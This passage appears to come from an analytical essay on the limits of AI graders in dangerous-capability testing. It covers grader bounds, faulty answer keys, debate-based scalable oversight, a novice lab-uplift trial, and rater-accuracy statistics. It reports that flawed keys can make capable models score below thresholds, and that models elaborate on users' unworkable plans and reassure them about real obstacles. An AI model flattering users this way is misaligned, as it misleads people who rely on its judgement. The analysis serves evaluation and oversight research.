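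They then prove that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the grader's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the candidate's answers are. This limits the saving to a factor of two, however many answers the grader marks.

An example close to the limit shows where the factor of two comes from. A candidate answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. The grader also makes five mistakes. It fails all five wrong answers, but it also fails five right ones. Its 90 passes are all correct, so having experts check them would add nothing. But each of its ten fails is as likely to be a right answer as a wrong one.

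Without the grader, the variance in the true marks, which determines how many labels the testers need, is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 per answer. With the grader, the only uncertainty left is in the tenth of answers it failed, each of which is equally likely to be right or wrong and so has a variance of 0.25. The average variance per answer falls to 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 53% of the original, so τ is 1.9. As the candidate gets closer to perfect, τ approaches 2. The grader's false alarms are as common as the errors it is meant to catch, and only an expert can tell them apart. With other patterns of mistakes, the grader saves fewer labels.

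The example also shows why high agreement with experts can mislead. A grader that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the experts 95% of the time here but save them no work. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 95% agreement could overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five. It can therefore reliably rank two models only if they are more than ten points apart, and leading models are often closer than that.

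A weak grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those answers are right. Candidate A gets the same 80 right and five more, while candidate B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The grader marks its own mistakes as correct, so A, which shares 15 of them, scores 95, and B, which shares only five, scores 85 despite being the better model. In a dangerous-capability test, this is worse than inflating every score, because the more capable model looks weaker. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a candidate is right wherever the grader is, and on other questions too, corrections improve the value of each expert label by at most 12.5%.

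Real models show a milder version of the same effect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the questions correctly. Using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading models of 2024. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a grader that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and the ranking stayed almost intact. This supports the second view quite strongly, because gaps in a grader's knowledge, unlike random mistakes, favour the candidates that share them.

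In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

Some of the theorem's assumptions leave room for better results. It treats judging an answer as about as hard as producing it, which may be false. It covers average scores, so it doesn't apply to a grader that points out a flaw for a person to confirm. Testers could also sample more cleverly, for instance subject by subject, though in the experiments this rarely raised the saving above a factor of two for the strongest models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a way to build the grader's rates of wrongly passing and wrongly failing answers into the estimate. If testers already have reliable limits on those rates, they have information that the theorem doesn't assume. But the rates can change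 from one model to the next, and testers have the least experience with a new model.

Another assumption, that experts can supply correct labels at some price, makes the theorem too optimistic for the hardest work. Experts can't supply them above the expert ceiling, so halving the number of labels needed doesn't help there.

### Using a stronger grader

Someone who accepts the theorem can still argue that testers should choose a grader better than the candidate. Dorner and colleagues address this case, showing that if the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the candidate, with ε no greater than 1, the saving is at most a factor of 2/ε. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the candidate could save up to a factor of four, and one that makes a tenth as many could save up to a factor of 20, though the actual savings may be much smaller.

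This reply works for most models, because a company can have its flagship model grade a smaller one. But no stronger grader exists for the most capable model in the world, and safety frameworks matter most for that model, since it is likely to be the first to reach a new level of danger. If a company kept an even stronger model in reserve for grading, that model would be the most capable one and would itself need testing.

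The remaining candidates for grader are an older model (such as the o1-preview that OpenAI used in 2025), a rival's model of similar strength, or the model itself. If the rival's model is equally accurate, ε is about 1 and the limit is again two. Self-grading adds a further problem, since Krumdick and colleagues found that graders on average passed more wrong answers when the answers were their own. The gap was particularly large without a human reference.

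A model that is weaker overall than the one it grades might still be a useful grader in a subject it knows better. The evidence so far is discouraging. When Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4 grade two stronger models, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two in all 57 MMLU subjects. Even when a stronger Claude model graded GPT-4, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two in only six subjects.

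Testers could instead combine several graders, which helps where the graders have different gaps in their knowledge. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging can't remove an error that all the graders share. Models that learned from much the same published material probably share many errors.

The more promising option is to give the grader advantages that the candidate lacked, such as more time, web search or repeated attempts. The same model could then be more accurate as a grader than it was as a candidate, which would lower ε. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* gives this some support, since extra reasoning made a difference once the rubric was removed. But the graders in *No Free Labels* reasoned before answering and took a majority vote over five attempts, and they still did badly on questions they couldn't answer. The gain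 probably depends on whether the grader can find or work out what it is missing. More time can turn up a slip in a physics calculation, but it is less likely to supply laboratory know-how that rarely gets into print.

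## The view that the limit stays with the experts' answer keys and rubrics

Supporters of the third view accept Krumdick and colleagues' finding that a human-written answer lets a grader mark questions it couldn't answer itself. They argue that this works only because someone who knew the answer wrote it down. A grader with a key therefore just applies the experts' knowledge faster, and it will repeat their errors and omissions.

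To test this, researchers need keys that they know to be wrong.

### Physics answers marked against true and false solutions

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five leading models, all since superseded, mark physics answers that people had already marked. Of these, 771 were answers to Durham University exam questions, which the models marked without solutions because Durham doesn't release them. The other 1,151 were answers to shorter questions from British school exams and university textbooks. Each model marked these with no solution, with the correct one and with a false one. The researchers made the false solutions by having a language model alter the correct ones in simple ways, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or introducing a factor-of-ten error.

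The figures below give the average gap between the grader's mark and the human mark on the 1,151 shorter questions, as a share of the marks available. For comparison, the individual human markers differed from their own majority verdict by 0.051.

| Grader | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
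| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Average of the five marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

The correct solution helped every grader, which is consistent with both the second and the third view. The false one is more informative, because every grader did worse with it than with no solution. The effect is clearest on the 652 answers to which the human markers gave full marks, where the graders' marks were off by about 4 to 12% of the marks available with no solution and by 29 to 60% with a false one. So the graders could mostly recognise these answers as right, but they marked many of them down for not matching the key.

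The ranking of the answers held up much better. Yeadon and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 when grader and humans put the answers in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For the average of the five marks, it was 0.849 with no solution, 0.885 with the correct one and 0.772 with the false one. This counts against a strict version of the third view. A grader that only compared answers with a false key would have failed right and wrong answers alike, since hardly any would match, and the correlation would have been far lower. The marks must have partly reflected the graders' own knowledge.

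A poor answer key might therefore be enough to tell which of two models is better. But determining whether a model has crossed a threshold requires accurate marks, and with a false key the marks were off by almost a third of the scale.

I would expect the ranking to suffer more in a real dangerous-capability test, for two reasons.

 

Old models wrote the answers: GPT-3.5 for all the shorter questions, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the exam questions. Their mistakes were often crude, such as a missing unit conversion, which makes good answers easy to separate from bad ones. The false solutions also contained errors unlike those experts make, such as a randomly doubled number. A common misconception in the key favours every candidate that shares it, which a random error does not do.

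### Good answers that the rubric leaves out

More often, a key is correct but incomplete, and the candidate gives a valid answer that its author hadn't thought of. Suppose a rubric on getting bread to rise in a cold kitchen gives two marks for finding the dough a warmer place and one for adding extra yeast. A baker who instead leaves the dough to rise overnight gets no marks, even though this method also makes a good loaf.

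In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine, using a system built mainly on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Independent reviewers checked 3,851 of the graded answers and judged 10.67% of the AI's evaluations incorrect. Some errors came from misread handwriting. The reviewers also found two main patterns. The grader took off too many marks for correct methods that the rubric didn't list, and it was too lenient towards answers that followed the expected steps but reasoned wrongly. Yu and colleagues don't say how many errors each pattern caused.

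They found a partial remedy. The system marked each answer twice, once with a fixed list of points and once with a looser rubric that allowed for uncommon approaches, and kept the higher mark. This brought its marks closer to the teaching assistants' than either rubric did alone. Keeping the higher mark can restore credit for an unusual method, but it can't correct a mark that was too generous.

The same problem is sharper in law, where lawyers can reach different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, that a single reference answer commits the grader to one line of reasoning. On one set of German cases, results reached by other reasoning were among the points on which the AI grader and the human graders disagreed most. Nagl also describes a Polish study with the opposite error, in which a grader with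 the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

A rubric can also leave out some of what the experts who wrote it know. In JudgmentBench, a test Nagl discusses, practising lawyers judged answers written at three levels of quality. Their judgements correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at 0.15 when they scored them with rubrics. The test exaggerates the gap somewhat, since its designers produced the quality levels artificially and hadn't checked the rubrics against graded answers. But it suggests that the limit in the third view is lower than the view's name implies. The grader is held to what experts wrote down in advance, which can be well short of what they would recognise in a good answer.

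### The arithmetic of a flawed key

If the experts' answer key for a 100-question test is wrong on ten questions, a candidate that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A candidate that repeats the experts' ten mistakes and gets everything else right scores 100%. One that repeats the ten mistakes and gets ten other questions wrong scores 90%, the same as the perfect candidate, although only 80 of its answers are correct.

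In general, the score is

(1 − e) × a + e × s,

where e is the share of questions on which the key is wrong, a is the candidate's accuracy on the remaining questions, and s is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key. A candidate that outgrows the experts' mistakes goes from s = 1 to s = 0. In the example, its true accuracy rises by ten points and its score falls by ten.

This assumes that the grader always follows the key. In the Durham study, graders given false solutions took off 29 to 60% of the marks for a correct answer. If graders did the same on the ten faulty items, the perfect candidate would lose roughly three to six points instead of ten.

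Testers are more likely to see scores level off than fall. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, quotes an observation that scores on several biology tests had stopped rising well short of 100%, which suggested errors in the tests. These tests included the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant knowledge. The standard therefore calls for companies to report who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it.

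It also asks them to say which scores, if any, would count as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A flawed key can make such scores misleading. If a company sets the threshold at 85% and a fifth of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 80%, which wrongly counts as evidence that it lacks the capability. Comparing the model with human experts may not reveal the problem, because experts who share the key's mistakes get credit for them.

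### Why this matters more for weapons-relevant work

In a dangerous-capability test, a route that the experts did not foresee may be the most important part of the answer, whereas a rubric that misses a valid method in an ordinary exam is unfair to one student. Safeguards and expert judgements of difficulty are both based on known routes, so a workable new one would matter more than another competent account of an old one.

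Nagl gives an example from law that also applies to dangerous-capability tests. Suppose a rubric gives four points for step A and six for step B, and a candidate handles A in a way that makes B unnecessary. The candidate scores four out of ten. If experts consider B the main obstacle, the candidate loses most of the marks because it found a way around that obstacle. Rescaling the total to four points would give it full marks, but then a short answer would count as much as a long one, and someone would have to decide whether the candidate had found a clever way to avoid B or had just left it out.

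The error therefore understates the danger, most of all for the most original work. Graders without a reference tend to be too generous, but testers can't count on the two errors cancelling out, because graders without a reference overrate poor but fluent plans, while graders with a rubric underrate good but unfamiliar ones. The problem is smaller for Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which concerns known weapons, than for CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

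Some common grading instructions make this limit worse. McCaslin and colleagues warn that overly rigid criteria can hide strong capabilities. But under the sample instructions in their own standard, the grader matches each step of an answer to the most similar step in a reference answer and awards a point only if the content is the same, so a step with no counterpart would earn nothing.

Testers can avoid some of this by checking what an answer achieves instead of how closely it follows a list. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio's set of practical biology tasks for AI agents, ranks fully automatic checks as the best way to score such tests, followed by validated AI grading, with human scoring only "in the worst case". In one task, the candidate programs a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA by a standard method, and software checks, for example, whether the program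 runs and uses the right volumes. The check works however the candidate wrote the program, and even when the candidate outperforms the experts. Two models got perfect scores, while nine experienced biologists averaged 0.20, though some of the biologists' errors were in the programming.

Liu and colleagues justify this ordering by speed and reproducibility. It doesn't show that testers no longer need experts' judgement, because experts still have to decide what the software should check. The ordering also applies only where software can check the result. For the most open-ended stage of their example pathway, they use questions with rubrics. If people must do the scoring, they recommend a clearly defined rubric that leaves as little as possible to judgement. Such a rubric makes the marks more consistent, but it also discourages human markers from giving credit for anything it leaves out.

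### Telling the grader to question the key

Testers can tell the grader not to treat the answer key as final, and some already do so for mathematical proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses instructions that describe the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution" and the marking scheme as advisory. But if the reference has a final answer, the instructions still require the proof to reach it, so the grader may accept a different method but not a different answer.

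Instructions like these don't guarantee the behaviour. The graders in the Durham study had been told to be strict but to give credit for clearly correct alternative methods. They had not been told that the solution might be wrong. When given a false solution, all five graders still gave no marks to five answers that the human markers considered fully correct.

More reasoning had mixed effects. When Yeadon and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to work step by step, its error with false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253, still higher than the 0.108 it had when working step by step with no solution. A related DeepSeek model that reasons by default did worse, at 0.391. Yeadon and colleagues suggest it may have used its extra reasoning for the comparison with the key.

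*Judging Against the Reference* found that AI graders sometimes overrule an answer key without being asked, but mainly when the key is absurd. The study replaced correct references with either an unrelated answer of the same type or a plausible wrong one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the key 49.8% of the time when the replacement was unrelated and 77.1% of the time when it was plausible. GPT-5, the newer model, followed it 95.3% and 98.1% of the time. The task was to follow the reference, so GPT-5 did it well. But experts' mistakes are usually plausible, and GPT-5 would have marked answers according to nearly all of them.

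Encouraging graders to trust themselves more can also make their marking worse. When the graders in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) relied on their own answers, they got worse at marking questions they had answered wrongly, because they could penalise a right answer for differing from theirs. GPT-4o also got worse at marking such questions in the study by Krumdick and colleagues. To show that a grader challenges keys reliably, a study would have to count both the wrong keys the grader catches and the right ones it overrules. None of these studies did this for graders told that the key might be wrong.

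A more modest plan is for the grader to pass doubtful cases to a person. In the Durham study, disagreement among the five graders predicted their errors well on the shorter questions. When they marked without a solution, the 20% of answers they disagreed on most accounted for 59% of the total error. But disagreement predicted errors much less well on the longer exam questions, and on essays it was worse than picking at random. Weapons-relevant plans are probably more like the longer questions and essays. Disagreement also can't reveal an error when every grader follows the same faulty key, as with the five correct answers that all got zero.

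Nagl proposes that AI graders send any reasoning the rubric doesn't cover to the human examiner. Experts would then judge the answer itself, much as the contributors to *TheoPhysEval* corrected their solutions after a model gave different answers. That would raise the limit from what the experts wrote down to what they can recognise as correct. But the grader would have to distinguish an answer the rubric doesn't cover from a bad one, and Nagl says that in law nobody has yet tested graders on defensible alternative answers.

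## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it

Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. If the same were true of weapons-relevant answers, an AI grader could mark work far beyond its own ability to produce, and gaps in its knowledge would matter much less. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) says that using weaker models to oversee stronger ones rests on the fundamental assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

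Suppose an assessor, whether a person or a model, usually gets a set of questions wrong. Judging answers to those questions is easier than producing them if the same assessor, with the same time and tools, can still tell other people's right answers from their wrong ones much better than chance. A higher success rate at judging than at answering proves little by itself, because someone who guesses at an open question is almost never right, while someone who guesses whether an answer is correct will be right half the time if half the answers are correct.

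Dorner and colleagues proved that, when testing the most capable model, a grader can save more than half the expert labels only if its marks are right more often than the candidate's answers, not just more often than chance.

Judging an answer can't be easier than producing it for every question, since most of the graders that Krumdick and colleagues tested did little better than chance when judging answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. Whether it is easier depends largely on what it takes to establish whether the answer is correct.

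### What settles an answer

Sometimes a test or a proof checker is enough to judge an answer. Making a timetable for a school with 40 teachers may take days, but a short program can confirm in a second that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. Proof checkers, which verify every line of a formal mathematical argument, work the same way. The premise that judging is easier than producing holds very well here, because running the check takes no expertise once someone has written it. But the check has to cover every requirement, since a timetable could pass this one and still give a teacher nine lessons in a row.

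Other answers break into steps that a weaker judge can check. The treasurer of a village fête might need a weekend to draw up the accounts, but a neighbour who couldn't have done it can still compare each entry with its receipt. This check covers only what is on the page, so it won't reveal an unpaid bill that the treasurer left out.

Some answers can be checked only by experiment. A recipe for baking bread at 3,000 metres with a newly bred grain may have quantities that add up and instructions that all sound sensible, but nobody knows whether the loaf will rise until someone bakes it. An experienced baker will guess better than a beginner, mainly from having seen many loaves succeed or fail.

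A long plan usually contains all of these. In a plan for a new bakery, software can check the staff rota, a bookkeeper can go through the budget line by line, but only customers can show whether anyone wants the bread.

### Debates before a weaker judge

Most experimental evidence on checkable steps comes from debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a false argument has a weak step and the opponent will point it out, so the judge only has to check that step. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

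Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long, each with two possible answers. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote from it, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. When the researchers selected the most persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

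These are large gains, but the judges could have understood the story if they had been given it. A verified quotation is also close to ideal as a step that a judge can check. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore covered nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

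Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a better baseline. Compared with that, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. It helped much less on the text questions where the debaters and the judge had the same information. GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B did better without debate.

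One variation by Kenton and colleagues is closer to grading. The consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway, and judges were just as convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. An AI grader that reads a candidate's answer and justification is in much the same position. When an opponent also took part, the judges caught far more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

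In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a problem and defend its solution. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge who could see the problem and the solution decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, so the researchers knew which solutions were correct.

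The last column of the table shows the change in the judge's score compared with consultancy, in percentage points. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge that passes everything scores poorly.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
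| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, yet it became much better at judging solutions to them once it had a critic. This fits the premise that judging an answer is easier than producing it, since someone who can't find the rule behind a puzzle can still see that a proposed rule fails on one of the examples. In the three pairings where the critic helped, most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have passed.

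In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to add. With a critic present, the judges also checked less for themselves and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is the better assessor and the judge verifies its claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but testers could check both conditions before relying on debate. A single critique with no rebuttals worked about as well as a full debate, so the method would take few resources.

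People also benefit from debate, although the largest recent study found a modest effect. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 non-specialists choose between pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the participants in each experiment to start with a mistaken belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Consultancy produced no improvement. Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs but still left the judges wrong more than 40% of the time. The best arrangement, a weighted vote among several people, reached 65.3%.

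AI judges in the same study had mixed results. Without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Larger panels of AI judges did no better than smaller ones. In panels without diverse members, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, while in diverse panels the reverse was true. This is another reason to doubt that several similar graders are safer than one.

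Weak judges may need a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a 2026 study, two models worked through their disagreements step by step and gave the judge the result. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse, perhaps because they could learn more from watching the models argue.

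In all these experiments, the judges were only moderately weaker than the debaters or lacked a particular document. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the capability gap grows. They gave models chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger side should win about ten of every eleven contests. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading judges when they debated.

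Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on. The chain fails if any link fails, so two links that each hold 80% of the time give a chain that holds 64% of the time. For debate, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success across a gap of 400 points, and a lower chance across wider gaps. The decline matters more than the exact number, because the estimate comes from fitted curves and models that are now old. Even where a weaker judge can check the steps, there is a limit to how much weaker it can be.

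Debate seems to work best when the stronger model can give the judge something to verify, such as a quotation, an input that makes a program fail, or an example that breaks a proposed rule. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to areas such as scientific experiment design, where no program can check the answer.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

Laboratory work allows a direct comparison between text-based tests and physical results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

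Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff assessed the samples with laboratory instruments, without knowing which group had produced them.

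Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of those without (6.6%). Subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Active Site had chosen the models partly for their scores on written tests of biological knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting, where leading models were already outperforming experts.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the models of that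 time gave novices a very large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

Some of the shortfall came from bad answers that the novices couldn't recognise as bad. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first orders sooner than the internet group, but their orders were correct about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can filter out such mistakes, while novices may not know enough to.

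Another part probably had nothing to do with the quality of the text. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, above any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that written instructions don't. An AI grader could mark every written answer correctly and still overestimate how much those answers would help a beginner.

The experts' predictions were also wrong in both directions. DNA assembly and virus production were much harder for novices than consultation and pilot tests had suggested. Experts expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but it was easier than they predicted. If specialists misjudge ordinary laboratory work this badly in advance, there is little reason to expect a grader trained on their writing to do better.

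These models date from mid-2025, and today's are considerably stronger, so a new trial might find a larger effect. But stronger models would also score higher on the written tests, so a higher score alone can't show whether the gap between performance on written tests and performance in the lab has closed.

### Telling workable plans from unworkable ones

Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5.1, offers evidence about how well models can judge a plan. In a test reported in April 2026, ten biologists with doctorates, but no background in biological weapons or defence, each had up to 16 hours to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. Outside experts found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model elaborated on users' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

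Anthropic concluded that the model "does not yet distinguish workable approaches from unworkable ones" well enough to replace specialist knowledge. Specialists, however, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios.

The same model did well on automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In another exercise, biologists used it to write a complete procedure for a known virus, and graders checked the result for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The procedures contained an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete procedure.

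Whether judging is harder than producing depends on what counts as producing. Suppose a model writes ten bread recipes for a newly bred grain, and one of them would work. The model has produced a working recipe, but if it can't identify which one works, judging is the harder skill, and someone has to bake from the recipes to find out. Mythos Preview seems to have been in a similar position, since reviewers praised it for generating many ideas quickly but faulted it for failing to separate the valuable ones from the implausible ones.

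The weakness appears again in later models, though the evidence is more mixed. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic initial plans and reassured users about real practical obstacles. It readily revised the plans when users challenged it. But some of Anthropic's science fellows said the model pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, although they needed their own expertise to ask the right questions, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

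Later that month, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. The November card for Mythos 5.2, in the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant, overestimated how new its ideas were, and had trouble telling which technical details mattered most. Yet 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished the exercise in the 16 hours available without the model. Over these seven months, the models became more useful for producing plans, but complaints about their judgement of plans recurred.

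This evidence is limited as a test of AI grading because the models were working as assistants, not marking finished plans. An assistant may defer to a user's bad idea even if it would have spotted the flaw when told to look for one. Mythos 5.1 revised its plans when challenged, which could reflect an ability to spot flaws that it hadn't used earlier, or just more deference. A fair test would give the model workable and unworkable plans written by other people and ask it to sort them.

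Such a test would require knowing which plans work, and for weapons nobody can responsibly find out. The experts who called the models' plans unworkable were also judging from text. Their verdicts deserve more weight than a model's because they have seen similar work succeed and fail, but the trial at Active Site shows how far off expert expectations can be. Several Mythos Preview reviewers found the model most helpful in the areas they knew least, and one reviewer warned that they might have been missing its errors there.

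### Where the premise holds in dangerous-capability tests

The assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it is safest for capture-the-flag tests of hacking, because a script can mark even attacks that the assessors couldn't have carried out themselves. The same goes for biology tasks with measured results or software checks, such as Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task or the laboratory-robot programs in *ABC-Bench*. The assumption also holds reasonably well for calculations and for claims about published research, where a critic can point a weaker judge to the faulty line or the misread source.

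Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade only because the person who wrote the answer key has already done the judging. For practical laboratory questions, that person often relied on years of trial and error at the bench. Counting questions leaves out this earlier work, so it makes weapons-relevant biology look easy to grade as well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how models help beginners with biology on a computer, drew on eight collections of tasks. Five are multiple-choice, one asks for short written answers, and two involve longer work with software tools.

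In the tests that decide the highest thresholds, graders must judge whether a long and partly original plan would work, and no answer key or software check can settle that. Assessors depend more on such tests as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Mythos Preview that the model had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, which left the company relying more on subjective judgement.

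Even for these plans, the premise is partly true, because rejecting a plan is easier than approving one. A grader can reject a plan after finding one fatal error, but to approve it, the grader must know that every step works, including steps nobody has tried. If the grader finds no flaw, the plan may be sound, or it may have flaws the grader can't detect. Assessors of a weapons-relevant plan most need to tell these two cases apart, and this is where judging has the least advantage over producing.

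## How a grader could be shown to be better than the experts who check it

If an AI grader could tell workable plans from unworkable ones better than the specialists can, testers would need evidence of this before letting its marks overrule the specialists' marks. Testers usually measure how often the grader agrees with the specialists, but this lowers the grader's score whenever it is right and the specialists are wrong.

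### Why agreement rewards copying

Suppose there are 2,000 answers, each either right or wrong. An expert judges 85% of them correctly, and an AI grader 95%. Their errors are independent, so the grader is no more likely to misjudge an answer the expert got wrong than any other.

| | Grader judges correctly | Grader misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judges correctly | 1,615 | 85 |
| Expert misjudges | 285 | 15 |

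With only two possible verdicts, the expert and the grader agree when both are right or both are wrong. They agree on 1,630 answers, or 81.5%. A grader that copied the expert would agree on every answer but misjudge 300 of them instead of 100.

The grader and the expert disagree on 370 answers, and the grader is right about 285 of them. A tester who treats the expert's verdicts as the truth counts all 370 as grader mistakes. The grader then appears to be right 81.5% of the time, which is less than the expert's real 85%, even though the grader is the better judge. Even a perfect grader would agree with this expert only 85% of the time, so any grader that agrees more often must be repeating some of the expert's mistakes.

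Close agreement with experts, such as RAND found, therefore can't show that a grader is better than they are. Adjusting a grader until it matches an expert, as OpenAI did with o1-preview, may even make it wrong in some cases where it was right and the expert was wrong.

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, note that computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. Walter and Irwig warn that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician is always right, at least compared with students, but that doing so biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

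One remedy, which *TheoPhysEval* used successfully, is to recheck the answers on which the grader and the experts disagree. In the example, that would mean rechecking 370 answers instead of 2,000. But the experts still have to recognise the right verdict when they see it, and they would not recheck the 15 answers that both they and the grader misjudged, because the two verdicts agree.

### Three raters and no answer key

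Statisticians can estimate accuracy without knowing the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a version for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. The procedure starts with a guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate how often each observer errs. It then improves the guess by giving more weight to the more reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

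A simple case needs only school algebra. Add a third rater who is right 80% of the time, and assume that all three make independent errors and that each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If two raters have accuracies p and q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:
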